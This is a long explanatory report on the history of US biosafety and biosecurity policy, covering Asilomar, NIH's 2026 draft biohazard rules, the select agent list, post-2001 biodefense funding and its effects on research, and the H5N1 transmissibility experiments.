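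But the protection was not permanent. Within nine years of Asilomar, courts were considering the deliberate release of engineered organisms, and within about ten, NIH's own committee was considering human gene transfer. The pressure came largely from clergy and a litigious activist, not from the biologists who had put the questions off.

Capron and the participants in the reunion he held in 2000 took the other view, that agreement was possible only because the agenda was narrow. Roger Dworkin, another of the lawyers at Asilomar, argues in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that legal institutions cannot cope well with rapid scientific advance because they learn of developments only after they have happened. If so, a quick agreement among scientists on a small question may be better than a long wait for agreement on a large one. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and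 colleagues, 2016) takes the first NIH Guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, though the Guidelines can prove this only for the question they covered.

The 2025 meeting was close to a test of Capron's claim. Three hundred people from six continents met in the same place to discuss five broad themes. They did not produce a joint set of rules, but published 27 "entreaties," each needing support from only a tenth of those present. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had attended both meetings, was disappointed by the lack of a clear agenda, according to Biosafety Now.

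The two meetings also differed in more than breadth. In 1975 most of the scientists wanted to end a pause on their own experiments, and NIH was waiting for recommendations. In 2025 nobody had stopped work until the meeting reached a result. The Cartagena Protocol also shows that agreement is possible on a wide agenda. More than a hundred governments settled a text that covered trade, the environment and even some social effects, although it took them about four years and one failed conference.

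Capron is probably right that the biologists had time to agree on little more than laboratory safety. This justifies postponing the other questions, but it does not explain why the organizers held no second meeting on them. The next comparable gathering at Asilomar was Capron's own, twenty-five years later. Capron does not defend the narrow approach for current problems. In an article excerpted by Genetic Literacy Project, he calls a group dominated by scientists too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle the wider issues that gene editing now raises.

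### The 2026 draft: from a technique to a hazard

NIH is now trying to bring unmodified germs under its biosafety oversight. In *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight*, its director, Jay Bhattacharya (2025), announced that the agency would extend its oversight beyond recombinant techniques, and that some common uses of those techniques might no longer need the scrutiny they once received. A slide in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) labels the current scope "technique-based" and the proposed one "risk-based."

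The draft itself, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), appeared on August 19, 2026. It would replace the Guidelines with a policy on biohazards. Research in a biomedical laboratory would need review if it posed a known or potential risk to human health and involved any of the following:

- natural bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause human disease
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants
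- toxins, prions and other proteins that clump together and spread
- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of these

Work with the unmodified tuberculosis bacterium, now outside the rules, would need approval from the full biosafety committee because the bacterium belongs to the second-highest of four risk groups. The university would also have to appoint a biosafety officer if the work took place at the second-highest containment level, as it normally does. Any accident in the laboratory that might have exposed someone would have to be reported to NIH within 24 hours. A single committee member could approve work with a milder natural germ, such as most strains of salmonella. Work with a newly discovered germ without a risk classification or a recommended containment level would need approval from both NIH and the committee.

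A harmless gene in a plasmid is less straightforward. Suppose a student puts a jellyfish gene for a green glow into the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. If the host were instead a harmless bacterium that the Guidelines do not exempt, the draft would simplify review. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of the two systems, a committee cannot currently delegate its reviews, but the draft would let one member approve plasmids with marker genes or other low-risk genes.

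But NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions* frees much work with the standard *E. coli* strain from review, and the draft contains no matching exemption. Under the draft, the student's experiment would avoid review only if her university decided that it posed no potential risk to human health and so fell outside the definition. Otherwise, she would need an approval that she does not need today. NIH says it wants to remove red tape for low-risk research, so it may well clear this up in the final version.

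The draft would also cover more privately funded work, because it applies to relevant research at any institution that receives any NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. CITI Program, which trains research staff, calls this one of the proposal's most consequential provisions. A company with no NIH funding would still not have to follow the policy, although NIH encourages it to follow the principles.

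The scope would shrink in other respects. The current Guidelines cover some research on modified plants and on microbes for cleaning up pollution, but the draft drops plants and excludes deliberate release. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) describes a disagreement about plants. Some participants thought that plant research with no medical purpose was outside a biosafety committee's job, while others wanted to keep the review so that experiments without a Department of Agriculture permit would still be examined. The definition also requires a risk to human health. Read literally, it leaves out a modified microbe that threatens only wildlife, even though committees would have to consider the environment when reviewing work that does qualify.

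Weapons and misuse still fall largely under other rules, including the July 2026 government-wide policy on the highest-risk experiments, which NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* lists separately. For clinical trials, the draft tells committees to focus on biosafety issues, such as whether a patient might shed a modified virus. It does not ask them to consider economic effects.

Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December. Under the draft, the rules would take effect six months after publication, so they are unlikely to cover the tuberculosis laboratory before June 2027.

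## How did biosecurity come to mean keeping dangerous germs from terrorists?

NTI traces the word "biosecurity" to the farm sector in the 1980s, and Koblentz (2010), in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, says it originally meant stopping natural diseases and pests from spreading among crops and livestock. In New Zealand, according to Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia, the term caught on in the 1990s, especially after Parliament passed the Biosecurity Act 1993. The country had long used quarantine stations and border inspections to protect its farms and forests from foreign pests, and people later began to worry about native plants too. According to UNEP's summary, *Biosecurity Act 1993* (1993), the Act deals with keeping out, eradicating and managing pests and unwanted organisms.

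None of this depends on intent. Harris explains in *Dual-Use Threats* that American officials were meanwhile worried about two other biological threats, laboratory hazards and foreign governments' weapons. Neither concern had much to do with terrorists.

### From shipping rules to possession

In 1995 a member of a neo-Nazi group obtained plague cultures through the mail. The following April, after this case and the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress passed an antiterrorism law that required the health department to list the most dangerous germs and toxins and to control their transfer.

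The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote the rules. It published a draft list, gave the public 30 days to respond and received 67 letters. CDC's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) reports that it then dropped four microbes, added two, and made larger changes to the toxins. The final list had about forty entries. From April 1997, anyone sending or receiving anything on it had to register, and both sides had to complete a form that the police could consult. A registered laboratory also had to meet the right biosafety level in the manual that CDC and NIH had published in 1984, so a rule meant to stop terrorists made biosafety advice legally binding.

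The rule covered only transfers of dangerous agents, although Congress had declared in the 1996 law that the government should regulate possession too. A laboratory that had kept the anthrax bacterium in its freezer for years without sending or receiving any did not have to register.

In the fall of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people and injuring seventeen. The government soon pointed to an American microbiologist who had obtained the strain from a culture collection. Issues in Science and Technology's *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* describes how this raised doubts about whether laboratories were secure and scientists could be trusted. Some experts thought the wider alarm was excessive. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Weapons* reports their view that such weapons are much harder to make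 and use than people often suggest. It also notes calls for a proper national threat assessment, so that fear of vulnerability alone would not drive policy.

In October 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it a crime to possess any biological agent without a peaceful justification and barred certain people from having listed agents. According to Harris, prosecutors had previously had to prove hostile intent, but suspects now had to show that their purposes were peaceful. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 extended registration to every laboratory that possessed or used a listed agent, and ordered the Department of Agriculture to set up parallel controls for threats to animals and plants.

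Harris writes that efforts to keep germs from terrorists "came to be known as biosecurity" at about this time, while Koblentz dates the new meaning to the late 1990s. On either account, Congress passed the 1996 law before the word acquired this meaning, which supports the view that the definition followed events. WHO included "laboratory biosecurity" in its biosafety manual in 2004, and the US manual had a similar definition by 2007.

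### How the list works

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the health secretary to list every agent and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health. The secretary must consider how the agent affects people, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. The secretary must also consult scientists and other agencies, and review the list at least every two years. These criteria cover the harm an agent could do but not how easily somebody could steal it or make a weapon from it, although the secretary may add other criteria.

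Before a university team can study the anthrax bacterium, the university must register with CDC or with the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service, APHIS, and show a lawful purpose. It also needs written plans for security, infection prevention and incident response, and it must pass an inspection. According to *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the program, the registration lasts three years and inspectors often return unannounced. The team must promptly report any theft or loss. A hospital laboratory that finds the same bacterium in a patient's sample is exempt if it reports the finding and then destroys the sample or transfers it as the rules direct.

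Only people with a legitimate need may handle the bacterium. The university sends their names to the government, which checks them against criminal, immigration and national security databases. The government must refuse anyone the law calls a restricted person. Harris's examples include fugitives, people facing or convicted of serious criminal charges, people in the country illegally, and foreigners from countries on the US terrorism list. Officials may also refuse someone whom an intelligence or police agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. A rejected scientist can ask for a review, but the government may rely on evidence she never sees.

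Possessing a listed agent is a crime for a restricted or unregistered person, and the maximum penalty is ten years in prison, according to a U.S. Congress report. Recent figures suggest that refusals are uncommon. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) denied access to 18 people in 2024. By comparison, Harris reports that about eleven thousand people at 316 facilities had approval in 2014.

### From germs to knowledge

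In February 2001 a group of Australian scientists published an experiment in which they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier while looking for a contraceptive to control mice. People worried that someone might apply the same idea to a human virus. Guarding the freezers where germs are stored would not prevent this, because the information was already published.

That summer the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee under Gerald Fink, a biologist at MIT. Its report, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), separated the risk that someone would steal a dangerous agent from the risk that research results would help someone create a new one. It concluded that existing rules might keep laboratory workers and their surroundings safe, but that no review body had the authority to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse before it began.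 The committee proposed such a review for seven kinds of experiment, those that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs
- make a germ more harmful, or a harmless one dangerous
- make a germ spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- make a germ or toxin usable as a weapon

The local biosafety committees that had grown out of Asilomar would be the first reviewers, and would now have to consider misuse as well as safety. Difficult cases would go to NIH. The plan was economical because it used existing committees, but their quality varied. A 2004 survey described by Harris found that scores of biotechnology companies had no registered committee, and that many registered committees never met or gave blanket approvals. The Fink committee acknowledged that its system would not stop a determined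 individual, and would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

The government accepted another of the committee's proposals and created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in March 2004. In 2007 the board recommended a narrower system. Researchers would make the first judgment, and their only test would be whether others could directly misapply the knowledge, products or technology from their work to threaten health, agriculture or the environment. The seven kinds of experiment became a guide to which research might meet that test.

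NIH and CDC flagged very little research when they applied this definition. NIH reviewed two sets of its own projects, of 3,444 and 734. An initial screen picked out 113, and expert reviewers decided that two met the definition. CDC questioned eight manuscripts between 2007 and 2010, when its scientists were publishing about 3,000 articles a year, and all eight were published essentially unchanged. Dangerous experiments may be rare, but both agencies were also judging their own work by a test that the board had called subjective.

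A wider policy came only in March 2012, after a public dispute over two bird flu projects that NIH had funded without considering misuse. Under this policy, which later rules have replaced, federal agencies had to review any project that used one of fifteen agents and toxins from the select agent list and might produce one of seven effects similar to Fink's. If the project also met the board's test, the agencies had to weigh its risks and benefits and plan how to reduce the risks.

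The policy covered research only if it involved one of the fifteen agents and was expected to produce one of the seven effects. A federally funded scientist who expected to make one of those agents more contagious came under it. The policy did not cover work to make any other germ more contagious, or vaccine tests against the fifteen agents that were not expected to produce any of the seven effects. It also left out classified and privately funded research.

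### The dispute over lists

By then a second National Academies committee, led by the microbiologists Stanley Lemon and David Relman, had criticized the whole approach. Its report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), states that "lists are inherently problematic." The select agent list left out synthetic organisms and the many biologically active molecules that drug researchers discover each year. The committee thought any list of future threats drawn up in 2006 would stay useful for months, not years. It also doubted that officials had always chosen agents on the best scientific evidence, and warned that people might feel safe about anything left off the list. It wanted officials to consider the properties that make an agent dangerous and how new technology could change those properties.

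Official reviews are slower than that. APHIS proposed removing agents from the list in January 2024, and five came off it in January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). If removing familiar germs takes a year, the list is unlikely to keep up with new ones.

Officials also applied the list to problems it had not been designed for. In the mid-2000s, companies that make DNA to order began checking whether customers were asking for parts of dangerous germs. Two industry groups agreed to look for known high-risk pathogens and for reasonably similar sequences. In 2010 the government issued voluntary guidance that asked companies to check only for sequences associated with select agents, which Harris judges weaker than the industry's own approach. Here the definition itself seems to have had an effect, since officials took a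 list written for shipments of germs and applied it to made-to-order DNA.

The main reply to the critics is that people can understand and enforce a list. A technician can look up whether the germ in her freezer is on it, which matters when a mistake could send someone to prison. Judging in advance whether somebody could misuse a research result is much harder. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who studied the program for lessons about regulating AI, argue that checklists suit well-understood hazards and require less expertise from inspectors. They report that by 2016 the program had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten institutions, out of roughly 300 then registered. Their favorable view of the program draws partly on interviews with three former CDC officials, who may be biased toward it.

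The record on some proposed drug-resistance experiments is probably better evidence for this side. Under the 2002 law, a scientist needs federal approval for specified genetic experiments on listed agents. Between 2006 and 2013 the health department received 91 such proposals and, Harris reports, did not approve 60. Violations led to fines of up to $1 million. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a much lower count of about ten experiments prevented by late 2021, so the two counts evidently measure different things. Even ten is more than the two projects that NIH identified with the advisory board's test, though NIH was reviewing ordinary research and these proposals were already known to be risky.

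Lemon and Relman's committee conceded that anyone with limited resources has to set priorities, and that this requires a list of some kind, perhaps several for different purposes. Canada has tried to combine the two approaches. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, a Canadian laboratory needs a license for potentially dangerous work, even with a newly engineered germ, and must assess the risks itself. Stricter rules apply to a list of germs already known to be dangerous. Proposals to make the American program more like Canada's have not succeeded. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why, but they suspect that the CDC may lack the necessary expertise or fear blame if its assessments prove wrong.

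### Insiders, states, accidents and natural disease

The anthrax letters do not fit well with the image of a terrorist breaking into a laboratory. In 2008 the FBI identified Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefense scientist who died before any trial, as the likely sender. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorized access, and barring fugitives and foreigners from hostile countries would not have stopped him.

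Officials responded by extending the list system. In October 2012 they removed 22 agents and toxins, added three viruses, and put eleven of the remaining 63 in a top group called Tier 1. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents now have to assess people's suitability before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards. So the omission of insiders could largely be fixed, although this happened eleven years after the letters.

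A registration rule for American laboratories cannot constrain a foreign government's weapons program. At its peak, the secret Soviet program employed about 65,000 people, many of them in apparently civilian facilities. Diplomats had spent years negotiating inspections to strengthen the 1972 weapons treaty, but the Bush administration rejected their draft in July 2001. The September 11 attacks came two months later, so the new concern with terrorists cannot explain the rejection. That concern may have influenced the United States' next proposal, which was to hold annual meetings on subjects such as laboratory security. Harris thinks these meetings produced few tangible results.

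American defense research also received less outside scrutiny. Neither the advisory board's responsibilities nor the 2012 policy covered classified work. Harris considers this especially unfortunate because research then planned for a new Department of Homeland Security center clearly fell within Fink's seven kinds of experiment. The department did set up an internal review in 2005, with special scrutiny for some dual-use work.

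The select agent program has to enforce safety as well as security, so it does cover accidents with listed agents. Accidents make up most of the incidents reported to it. In 2020 there were reports of 158 releases, 13 losses and no thefts, according to the Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2022). One release made a worker ill, and none endangered the public. There may have been no thefts because the controls work or because few people try to steal germs, and the figures don't show which.

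But the program covers particular agents rather than laboratories in general. *World at Risk*, the 2008 report of a congressional commission, observed that no single part of the executive branch oversaw all the country's high-containment laboratories. It also warned that the rapid growth in facilities and people handling select agents had increased the risk of accidents and of misuse by insiders. Expanding research to defend against terrorists had thus increased two risks that the new sense of "biosecurity" did not bring to mind.

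Natural outbreaks were the largest omission, and officials had already begun to treat them as security threats. In January 2000 the UN Security Council met to discuss AIDS in Africa, the first time it had treated a health issue as a threat to international security. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told the council that AIDS had killed more than 2.2 million Africans the year before, compared with 200,000 killed by violent conflict. The United States declared HIV/AIDS a national security threat soon afterwards. In 2003 SARS killed 774 people, more than a hundred times as many as the anthrax letters had.

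Lemon and Relman's committee defined biosecurity to include new and epidemic diseases as well as accidents and deliberate attacks. Koblentz supports a definition this broad because it would let officials compare threats and notice when reducing one makes another worse. But he acknowledges that a term covering every disease gives little help in setting priorities, and that too many constituencies may compete to control the policy. He suggests keeping the broad term and adding adjectives for the narrower meanings, as in "laboratory biosecurity."

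*Brucella*, a bacterium that naturally infects livestock and wildlife, illustrates the trade-off he has in mind. Three *Brucella* species were among the five agents that came off the list in January 2025. APHIS (2024) explained that the security rules had been holding back research on animal vaccines and diagnostic tests.

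## Did biosecurity money and rules change what scientists studied?

While the select agent rules made work on dangerous germs harder, Congress was paying for much more of it. Most of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds research on infections, allergies and the immune system. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives the institute's budget in millions of dollars:

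| Fiscal year | Biodefense | Everything else | Total | Biodefense share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2,041 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 2,340 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 3,607 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 4,142 | 39% |

Biodefense accounted for about three-quarters of the institute's growth between 2001 and 2004. The 2003 figures leave out another $371 million that Congress gave NIH for biodefense buildings. That is probably why Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, told the U.S. Senate that NIH as a whole had received $1.5 billion for biodefense that year.

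A budget is only a rough guide to what scientists study. Of NIAID's $1,600 million biodefense budget in 2004, $477 million went to research project grants, the usual way of paying a professor to run a study. NIAID also paid for vaccine development, regional research centers and high-containment laboratories. Biodefense's share of the institute's research project grants rose from 3 percent in 2001 (95 of 3,337) to 18 percent in 2004 (741 of 4,117). That is a very large change in three years, but the 2004 share is less than half of biodefense's share of the budget.

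NIAID used a separate list from the select agent list to decide what counted as biodefense. It covered more than 50 organisms in three categories. Category A held the gravest threats, such as smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. Categories B and C held germs that would be harder to use as weapons or less likely to cause widespread harm. The list included the SARS virus, influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and common causes of food poisoning such as salmonella.

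### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists argued in an open letter to NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, that the agency was diverting money from research that mattered for public health to research that mattered mostly for biodefense (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005, *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*). All of the signers had received NIH grants in bacteriology and the study of fungi, or had helped to award them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*.

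Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, counted grants in NIH's public database for fiscal years 1996 to 2000 and for the period from the start of fiscal year 2001 to January 2005. NIAID grants that mentioned a priority bioweapons agent rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457, or 27 percent. Grants for model microbes, the well-studied species that biologists use to learn how cells work, fell from 490 to 289, or 41 percent.

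NIAID replied on March 17 that these figures were misleading. The analysis relied on four of NIH's review panels, but 21 panels reviewed the institute's grants in bacterial physiology in 2000, and 30 did in 2004. The second period was also eight months shorter than the first. And a search for "plague" also finds grants that mention the word in their summaries but don't study the plague bacterium.

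The shorter period explains only part of the decline. If NIH made awards evenly through the year, comparing annual rates reduces the fall for model microbes from 41 to 32 percent, and the fall for other disease-causing microbes from 27 to 16 percent. It also makes the rise in bioweapons grants steeper. But the letter may have understated the change, because its second period starts a year before the anthrax attacks and more than two years before most of the biodefense money arrived.

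The choice of panels made a bigger difference. NIH (2005) published the panels' yearly totals in slides for a meeting that May. The four panels accounted for between 222 and 228 awards a year from 2000 to 2002, then 144 in 2003 and 119 in 2004. NIH was also sending more applications to temporary panels attached to the same four, and awards from those rose from 54 in 2000 to 123 in 2004. With the temporary panels included, awards fell 12 percent between 2000 and 2004, from 276 to 242, after a peak of 341 in 2003. Counting only the four panels gives a fall of 46 percent, which makes the letter's case look stronger.

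Of the 34 awards lost, 23 were at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which supports basic biology. That institute can't have received much of the biodefense money, because NIAID spent about 95 percent of it. NIAID made 158 awards through these panels in 2000 and 154 in 2004. Some of the 2004 awards were presumably for biodefense, so NIAID's awards for ordinary bacteriology may have fallen even though its total barely changed.

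Grants had become harder to win in any case. The same panels handled 876 applications in 2000 and 982 in 2004, and the share funded fell from about 32 percent to 25 percent. Carol Gross, a microbiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who signed the letter, told UCSF (2005) that she had kept her own grants but many excellent scientists had not, and that it was "very, very difficult for young people entering the field."

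NIAID also reported that, across its whole portfolio, it had 3,242 research project grants outside biodefense in 2001, 3,478 in 2003, and an estimated 3,280 in 2005. Spending on these grants rose by more than a fifth between 2001 and 2005. NIAID therefore did not shrink its other research as a whole. But the total includes work on HIV, malaria, asthma and organ transplants, so it could have held steady even if basic research on bacteria declined.

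The timing favors NIH's explanation for the shortage of grants, that Congress had finished doubling the agency's budget. NIAID's other grants increased in 2003, the year biodefense spending jumped, and declined only after general growth slowed. By June 2005 the NIAID newsletter warned researchers to expect an increase of 1.3 percent, less than inflation. Some of the critics may also have doubted that biodefense was the cause. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reports that a second protest letter, from 77 scientists at NIH itself, avoided blaming biodefense in the way the first had.

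The microbiologists were right that research on bioweapons agents had grown enormously and that some of them were finding it harder to win grants, but their figures don't show that biodefense had taken the money.

### Was the money really new?

Fauci's main answer to the letter was that the Bush administration had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefense. If NIH had not taken the money, he said, other departments would have spent it for similar purposes without NIH's usual scientific review. This is plausible, but grant counts cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Congress might also have given more money to the rest of NIH if it had not just given the agency so much for biodefense.

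In at least one clear case, biodefense took money from other research. The White House budget office told NIAID to develop and obtain a new anthrax vaccine, which cost $233 million (Birmingham, 2003, *The growing pains of biodefense*). Congress took back the money intended for the purchase because it didn't think NIH should be buying medicines, but NIAID still had to get the vaccine. Fauci called this "an unfunded mandate" and spread the bill over two years. Half of the 2003 payment came from the biodefense budget and half from AIDS and other research.

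If the two yearly payments were equal, the other programs lost about $58 million, or a little over 2 percent of their budget for 2003. NIAID found the money by cutting six months from the grants it funded that year, so a five-year grant lasted four and a half years. Biodefense researchers lost time too. Alex Strongin, whose team was looking for a drug against anthrax, told Birmingham that his four-year grant had lost six months.

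NIAID therefore overstated its case in 2005 when it wrote that the new funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious diseases. But the diversion was small compared with the new money, and Fauci had arranged for biodefense funds to cover all of the second year's cost.

### New research or new labels?

Scientists noticed the money available for biodefense. Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* opens with Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist in Wisconsin who studied how bacteria sense oxygen and was wondering whether to move into biodefense. NIAID set up 11 regional centers for biodefense and emerging diseases. A later National Academies report found that the centers involved nearly 500 lead scientists, most of them new to biodefense.

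Application data also suggest that scientists moved toward biodefense. In 2004 NIAID funded 25.9 percent of the biodefense applications it received and 23.5 percent of the others. Based on those rates and the number of awards, roughly a quarter of all its applications were for biodefense. By then biodefense applicants had only slightly better odds than other applicants, as one would expect if scientists had kept moving toward the money until most of the advantage was gone.

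The money did not always go to the most experienced researchers. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania was one of only two US-based researchers known to have worked on a true smallpox protein before September 2001. NIAID turned her down for funding, and she told Birmingham that the reviewers may not have understood her work.

However, a scientist who is new to biodefense may already have been studying the same germ. NIAID explained that its general microbiology budget had paid for many studies of anthrax and plague before 2003, and that the biodefense budget then took them over. If a professor studied how the plague bacterium injects toxins into cells from 2001 to 2004, her grant would have moved from general microbiology to biodefense without any change in her research. NIAID pointed out that the transfer freed general funds for studying other microbes.

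Biodefense money also paid for research that few people would associate with terrorism. The letter had listed tuberculosis, salmonella infections and shigellosis, a form of dysentery, among the diseases of high public health importance. NIAID replied that all three received some biodefense funding. SARS did as well, on the grounds that a disease can spread naturally or through a deliberate release.

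To correct for these transfers, we would take the old anthrax and plague studies out of the non-biodefense total for 2001 and add the new work on salmonella and tuberculosis to the one for 2005. Research on ordinary diseases would then show more growth than NIAID's flat count of grants suggests, which would strengthen the agency's defense against the charge that it neglected public health. The same corrections would weaken its claim to have expanded research on likely weapons, because that research would show less growth than the rise from $42 million to $1,600 million.

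Totals for biodefense spending depend on how biodefense is defined. Sell and Watson (2013) added up spending across the federal government, including programs with significant biodefense goals but excluding funding solely for pandemic flu. NIAID's list included influenza, so a flu project could count as biodefense in NIAID's total but not in Sell and Watson's.

What a scientist writes can also change a grant's label. Someone who studies toxins in a harmless bacterium can mention plague in the summary, perhaps honestly, because the plague bacterium uses similar machinery. Ebright's search would then count the grant as bioweapons research, even though the scientist was still studying the harmless bacterium.

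Spending on particular organisms is harder to relabel, and here NIAID's figures show a striking pattern. Between 2000 and 2004, its funding for outside research on several common germs in food and water, which qualified for biodefense money, grew very fast:

- *Listeria*, by 203 percent
- *Vibrio*, the group that includes the cholera bacterium, by 206 percent
- *Salmonella*, by 270 percent
- *Shigella*, by 560 percent
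- *Campylobacter*, by 617 percent

NIAID attributed much of this growth to biodefense. Over the same period, its spending rose by 49 percent on *Helicobacter pylori*, the stomach bacterium that causes ulcers, and by 40 percent on malaria. When Bonnie Bassler defended the letter, she named cholera among the diseases that kill far more people than anthrax. Cholera was also on NIAID's list, and research on the group of bacteria that includes the one that causes cholera had tripled.

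This is probably the best evidence that the definition steered research. Fear of terrorism and a larger budget can explain why anthrax research grew, but they don't readily explain why research on *Shigella* grew so much more than research on the ulcer bacterium, unless *Shigella*'s place on the list mattered. The comparison is limited because NIAID chose which germs to report and gave only percentages, and a field that starts with a handful of grants can grow sixfold and still be small.

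### Papers on anthrax and Ebola

In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws. They counted papers, authors and newcomers, and mapped which organizations published together. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital germ that the laws did not restrict.

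Dias and colleagues found that both fields grew after 2002, with more papers and more authors, although many scientists had expected the rules to drive people away. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, as *Pathogen Security* recounts, argued that the rules might hinder research on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that collaboration within the United States did not suffer and that no small group of institutions became gatekeepers, despite fears of both. The US Army worked with outsiders more than before.

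Authors came and went faster in anthrax and Ebola research, but not in *Klebsiella* research. Some may have left because of the rules. Others may have tried the subject while money was plentiful and then moved on, as the public health dean Alfred Sommer had predicted in 2003. He told Birmingham that the funding would "draw lots of folks to the party" and that many would contribute little, though some bright people would make it their career.

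Joint papers by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but decreased for anthrax, and the anthrax decrease occurred only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. This is odd if controls on possession caused the decrease, because they should mainly affect people who keep the dangerous strains. American teams also dropped some foreign partners while working more closely with others.

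Casman says in Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the laws inhibited international work. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant that her laboratory had spent nine months trying to get a German institute's sample of the virus that had killed an American soldier. She said that other countries had adopted similarly strict rules, so a count of American laws would miss part of the problem.

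Anthrax and Ebola research produced fewer papers per dollar after 2002, according to Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. Anthrax researchers published about 17 papers for every million dollars of American funding before 2002 and about 3 afterwards. The figure for Ebola fell from 14 to 6.

### Why did each dollar produce fewer papers?

The rules took money and time away from research. Researchers told Casman that they were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls, and some said the paperwork made their work take twice as long. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a few drops from one container to another in the same laboratory. Hensley told Grant that clearance to enter her laboratory took her about a month in 1998, but took a newcomer six to nine months by 2010. Some of that delay came from the Army's own regulations, which went beyond the laws.

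However, a fivefold rise in cost is hard to explain by paperwork alone. If the work takes twice as long, the same team will publish about half as many papers. For output to fall from 17 papers to 3, guards and equipment would also have to use up most of the remaining money.

A rapid rise in funding could produce much of the fall in papers per dollar without any new rule. For example, if a field's funding rose from $1 million to $10 million while its output doubled from 17 papers to 34, the number of papers per million dollars would fall from 17 to 3.4. New money often pays for training and buildings before results, and some of it may go to vaccines and drugs, which yield few papers for their cost.

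Papers per dollar were also falling in fields unrelated to bioterrorism. Scientific American's *Diminishing returns?* describes a study of 200 leading American research institutions between 1988 and 2001, in which funding rose sharply and the yield of papers fell. The Scientist's *Is the NIH budget saturated?* reports no jump in American biology papers after NIH's budget doubled. The number of papers rose, but it also rose in countries whose research budgets had not doubled.

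Time lags could also explain the low ratio. A grant awarded in 2003 counts as spending immediately, but its papers may not appear until 2006 or later, especially if the scientist has to wait for a secure laboratory. If lags were the main cause, the ratio should have recovered as those papers came out, but if the rules were the main cause, it should have stayed low while they remained in force.

Dias and colleagues used *Klebsiella* as a control, but it cannot separate these explanations because it had neither the new rules nor the surge of money. *Salmonella* would be a more useful comparison. It was on NIAID's biodefense list and its funding more than tripled, but the security rules did not cover it because it was not a select agent. If papers per dollar fell as far for *Salmonella* as for anthrax, the money would be the likely cause.

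Anthrax and Ebola came under the same laws, so the much larger fall for anthrax suggests that something besides the laws contributed. This comparison is also inconclusive, because Ebola researchers already worked in the most secure laboratories and had less to change. The rules probably made research on both germs slower and more expensive, but the fivefold figure overestimates their effect.

Enthusiasm for bioterrorism research faded within about a decade. *The rise and fall of bioterrorism research* (2012), a journal editorial reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, notes that no major attack had happened and that the subject had dropped off scientific conference programs. By then the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had assessed only six papers.

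## What happened to experiments that were both an accident risk and a misuse risk?

The H5N1 strain of bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 it emerged that two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin, had made versions that spread more easily between mammals. According to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, these versions could travel through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people.

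Some critics feared that a hostile government or a well-trained terrorist might follow the published methods. Others feared that the virus could infect a laboratory worker and spread, even if nobody read the papers. The two risks needed different precautions, because keeping the methods secret would not prevent a leak and better air filters would not stop someone from copying the work elsewhere.

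Different bodies dealt with the two risks. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on misuse, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* in December 2011 to leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The following March, it reviewed revised manuscripts and recommended publishing both. The biosafety committees and inspectors responsible for each laboratory were the main bodies dealing with the risk of escape. None of these bodies had weighed the two risks together before the experiments began.

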